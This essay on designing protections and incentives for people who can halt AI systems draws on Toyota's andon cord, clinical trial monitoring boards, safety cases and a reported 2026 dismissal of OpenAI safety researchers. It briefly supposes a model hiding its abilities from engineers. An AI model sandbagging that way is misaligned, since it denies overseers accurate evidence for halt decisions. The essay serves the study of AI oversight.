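Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to report a problem, but most pulls don't stop the line. Pulling the cord lights a lamp and calls a team leader. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that part of the line stops without further action from anyone. The worker only has to report a doubt, and a more senior person quickly takes over the decision.

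According to a widely repeated comparison from the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. The difference may reflect distrust between Ford's workers and managers, but the plants differed in other ways too.

A plant in Fremont, California, offers a better comparison. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984, with mostly the same workers. Management had once kept the line moving almost no matter what. The new management encouraged workers to pull the cord, and quality improved dramatically. It also promised to avoid layoffs, and kept that promise when sales slumped in the late 1980s. Nobody can separate the effect of the cord from the effect of job security, but the workers' character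 clearly hadn't stopped them from reporting problems.

A team leader can usually see within minutes whether a part is loose, but an engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may need weeks to find out. A similar system at an AI company would therefore need longer halts, or leaders willing to act on weaker evidence.

### Data monitoring boards in clinical trials

A data monitoring board is a group of independent doctors and statisticians who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. The sponsor, the company or agency paying for the trial, usually can't see how the treatment groups compare. The board can recommend ending the trial if the treatment is harming patients, has already proved effective, or is unlikely to work. Boards often agree in advance on statistical limits for stopping, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

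In December 2006, a board monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients told Pfizer that 82 people taking its new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer stopped the trial almost at once and abandoned the drug, after spending about $800 million on it. If Pfizer had ignored the board and more patients had died, the decision would have been very hard to defend. A recommendation can work almost like a veto when everyone can later see that someone refused it.

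The control group also protects the board from blame for halting a trial. In 1989, a trial stopped giving patients two drugs that doctors were prescribing to suppress irregular heartbeats. By then, 56 of 730 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. These figures were strong evidence that the halt was necessary. A company that holds back an AI model can't observe what would have happened if it had released the model, so it can't defend its decision in the same way.

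Boards can also stop too soon. In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues found that trials that were stopped early because a treatment seemed to work tended to exaggerate its benefits. Early results sometimes look good by chance, and a board that stops at that point never sees the later results that would correct them.

### Six ways to change the expected blame

#### Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

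A fixed term makes ordering an unpopular halt less dangerous to an official's career. In the earlier example of two safety chiefs, it lowered the probability of danger at which a chief would order a halt from 38% to 9%, and Leaver's study of electricity regulators supports longer terms. But a fixed term gives little security without limits on dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, yet presidents dismissed directors in 1993 and 2017.

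Even strong limits on dismissing someone for a halt may fail if the employer can find another reason. A safety chief who halts a launch in March might lose the job in June for mishandling documents, and the accusation might be true. Someone independent therefore has to check the reason. A company could require its board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone with the authority to order a halt, though a committee that gets its information from executives may hear only their side.

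#### Legal protection for honest halts

Under Norwegian law, an employer can't hold a safety representative liable for losses caused by stopping work. A contract between United Steelworkers and the steel company Cleveland-Cliffs similarly protects ordinary workers. If the company disputes a danger, an arbitrator decides whether it was real and, separately, whether the worker acted in good faith. The company can't discipline a worker who was wrong about the danger but acted in good faith.

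Even members of data monitoring boards have sometimes lacked protection from lawsuits. In 2004, David DeMets and colleagues warned that some agreements protected the trial's sponsor but not the board's members, and proposed wording to correct this.

Anyone can claim good faith, and the claim is hard to disprove. The law also can't do much about a lost promotion or colleagues who stop inviting someone to meetings. An AI company could protect people who order halts from lawsuits and dismissal, but its own managers would have to deal with these smaller punishments.

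#### Short halts that lapse unless renewed

An unnecessary halt does less harm if it is short, so it should also attract less blame. US federal courts use this idea in emergencies. A judge can order someone to stop doing something without first hearing their side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason.

The June order against Anthropic's models had no published end date. For future orders, Maldonado proposes written notice, deadlines and a right of appeal. She also wants the government to try milder measures first, such as blocking only the dangerous function during repairs, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe.

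A halt that lapses automatically lets a dangerous system restart without anyone taking responsibility. A holder of the halt power who fears complaints can let the deadline pass. It would be safer to end the holder's emergency power at the deadline but keep the system off until a named executive signs for the restart. The holder would then have to justify a longer halt, and the executive would have to justify ending it.

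#### Written reasons for halting and for not halting

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report after a halt but not after a decision to do nothing. California's 2017 safety rule for oil refineries is more balanced because it requires refineries to record every recommendation to shut down a process because of a safety hazard, as well as every resulting shutdown. Refineries must also answer written hazard reports within 30 days. These records help investigators trace a missed halt by showing which warnings managers received and what they did about them.

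But managers who know that investigators will read the file may write less and discuss their doubts by phone. A deadline for answering each warning makes it harder to avoid leaving a record, because failing to answer is then a breach in itself. Anonymous reporting, which the California rule also guarantees, protects workers who are afraid to sign their warnings.

#### Equally thorough reviews of missed halts

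Every halt is visible immediately, but companies and governments usually review a decision to continue only after it has caused harm. They could correct this imbalance by also reviewing decisions to continue that ended well. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, and US regulators began a similar system for offshore oil in 2015. These systems collect warnings before anyone is hurt, but they depend on people choosing to report.

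An AI company could instead review a random sample of its decisions. Suppose it decides 200 times a year to continue a test or a release despite a warning, and 20 of those decisions are bad. A random sample of 20 decisions would include at least one bad one about nine times out of ten.

Outcome bias distorts reviews after a disaster. Random reviews can also reduce this bias by hiding the outcome from the reviewers, who should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

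#### A burden of proof on those who want to proceed

When the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed, as with OpenAI's safety cases, the person with halt authority doesn't have to prove danger. Britain applies this principle to offshore oil. According to the CSB, whoever controls an installation must show the regulator how they will make its major risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must also update this safety case when their plans change and review it every five years.

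Britain adopted the system after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Two connected platforms kept pumping while Piper Alpha burned, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop production on their own authority. A burden of proof works best before a dangerous activity starts, and it would not have made those managers decisive that night.

Maldonado argues that the government should have to show that foreign or openly available models don't already offer the same capability before it restricts an American model that a company hosts itself. This test might have prevented the June order. It makes sense when the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, because they can switch to another, but makes little sense when a model acts dangerously on its own, because the existence of similar models doesn't reduce the danger from that one.

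Requiring proof can also keep useful systems off the market indefinitely, as critics say of the FDA. The burden of proof should therefore be heavier for a new frontier model with internet access than for a minor update to a model people already use.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them had the authority to order a halt. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

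OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

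*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company checked their personal phones and saw that they had set the messaging app Signal to delete their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI has good reason to guard the designs of dangerous models, and deleted messages make a suspected leak harder to investigate. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

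The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They defended themselves in an open letter on 8 October and in separate posts on X:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that the company had asked to investigate the breach. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
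- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers' account is more specific, but they are defending their own reputations. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons. The three may also have broken a rule that managers had not previously enforced.

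Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also claim that the dismissals have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argue that if behaviour that was normal last month can now get someone fired, employees have to guess what is allowed. This is plausible, but the letter offers no survey or testimony from current staff. Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

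Someone with halt authority depends on people like these for evidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 AI systems are dangerous, and staff privately worry about 8 of those and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If they report every worry, only 2 of the 83 systems without a warning are dangerous, or 2.4%. If fear halves the reports about both dangerous and harmless systems, the figure rises to 6.6%. That is above the public's 5% threshold from the earlier example, so the public would want to halt even systems that nobody had warned about. If the person with halt authority still treats a lack of warnings as a sign of safety, they will miss more dangerous systems without knowing it.

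The dismissals may also affect people with halt authority directly, because they can see how the company treats employees who cause trouble. Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. An engineer with doubts about a model might now hesitate to take them to the head of safety, even if the dismissals were fair.

The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would help whichever account is correct. Staff could raise concerns without wondering whether they were breaking it, and the company would draw less suspicion when it acted against real leaks. The board's safety committee could also examine the evidence in private and publish only its conclusion.

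### Whether a protected holder would halt too often

If a rule protected people from blame for every halt, they might order too many, or stop a system to help a rival, gain influence or punish a company they dislike. Some critics suspected such motives behind the June order.

The table uses the earlier formula for blame, in which *F* is the blame for an unnecessary halt and *M* is the blame for a missed one. "Traced" means investigators always link a missed halt to the decision, though five people still share the blame.

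| Protection and review | *F* | *M* | Holder halts above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection; few missed halts traced | 1 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Protection for honest halts; few missed halts traced | 0.2 | 0.95 | 17% |
| No protection; every missed halt traced | 1 | 3.8 | 21% |
| Protection for honest halts; every missed halt traced | 0.2 | 3.8 | 5% |
| No blame for any halt; every missed halt traced | 0 | 3.8 | 0% |

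With these figures, partial protection and good records together give the 5% threshold the public would want. Complete protection from blame for halting leads a holder who cares only about blame to halt everything that carries any risk. Protecting the holder from blame for missed halts as well would be no better, because blame would then give the holder no reason to halt or not to halt.

Defenders of protection reply that a holder can be protected for honest mistakes and still have to give reasons and face a review. Under the Cleveland-Cliffs contract, for example, the arbitrator can find that a worker was wrong without punishing them. At an AI company, the same approach would expose some abuses, because a holder with a hidden motive would have to invent a safety reason, which reviewers could compare with the test results and the holder's treatment of similar models.

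This reply is persuasive for single mistakes but weaker for a sincere person with consistently poor judgement, who could order ten unnecessary halts in a row, all in good faith. The best solution is probably to judge the holder's decisions together at the end of a fixed term and appoint someone else if the record is bad. Another body should also be able to lift a particular halt sooner, in writing, without dismissing the person who ordered it.

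Engineers who raise alarms need wider protection than people with halt authority. An engineer who raises an alarm in good faith should face no punishment if it turns out to be false. A company also should not be able to blame engineers for not stopping a system, as Tosco's managers blamed their workers, when stopping it was never the engineers' job. A chief executive or safety chief who accepts halt authority takes on that job and should have to answer for failing to order a necessary halt.
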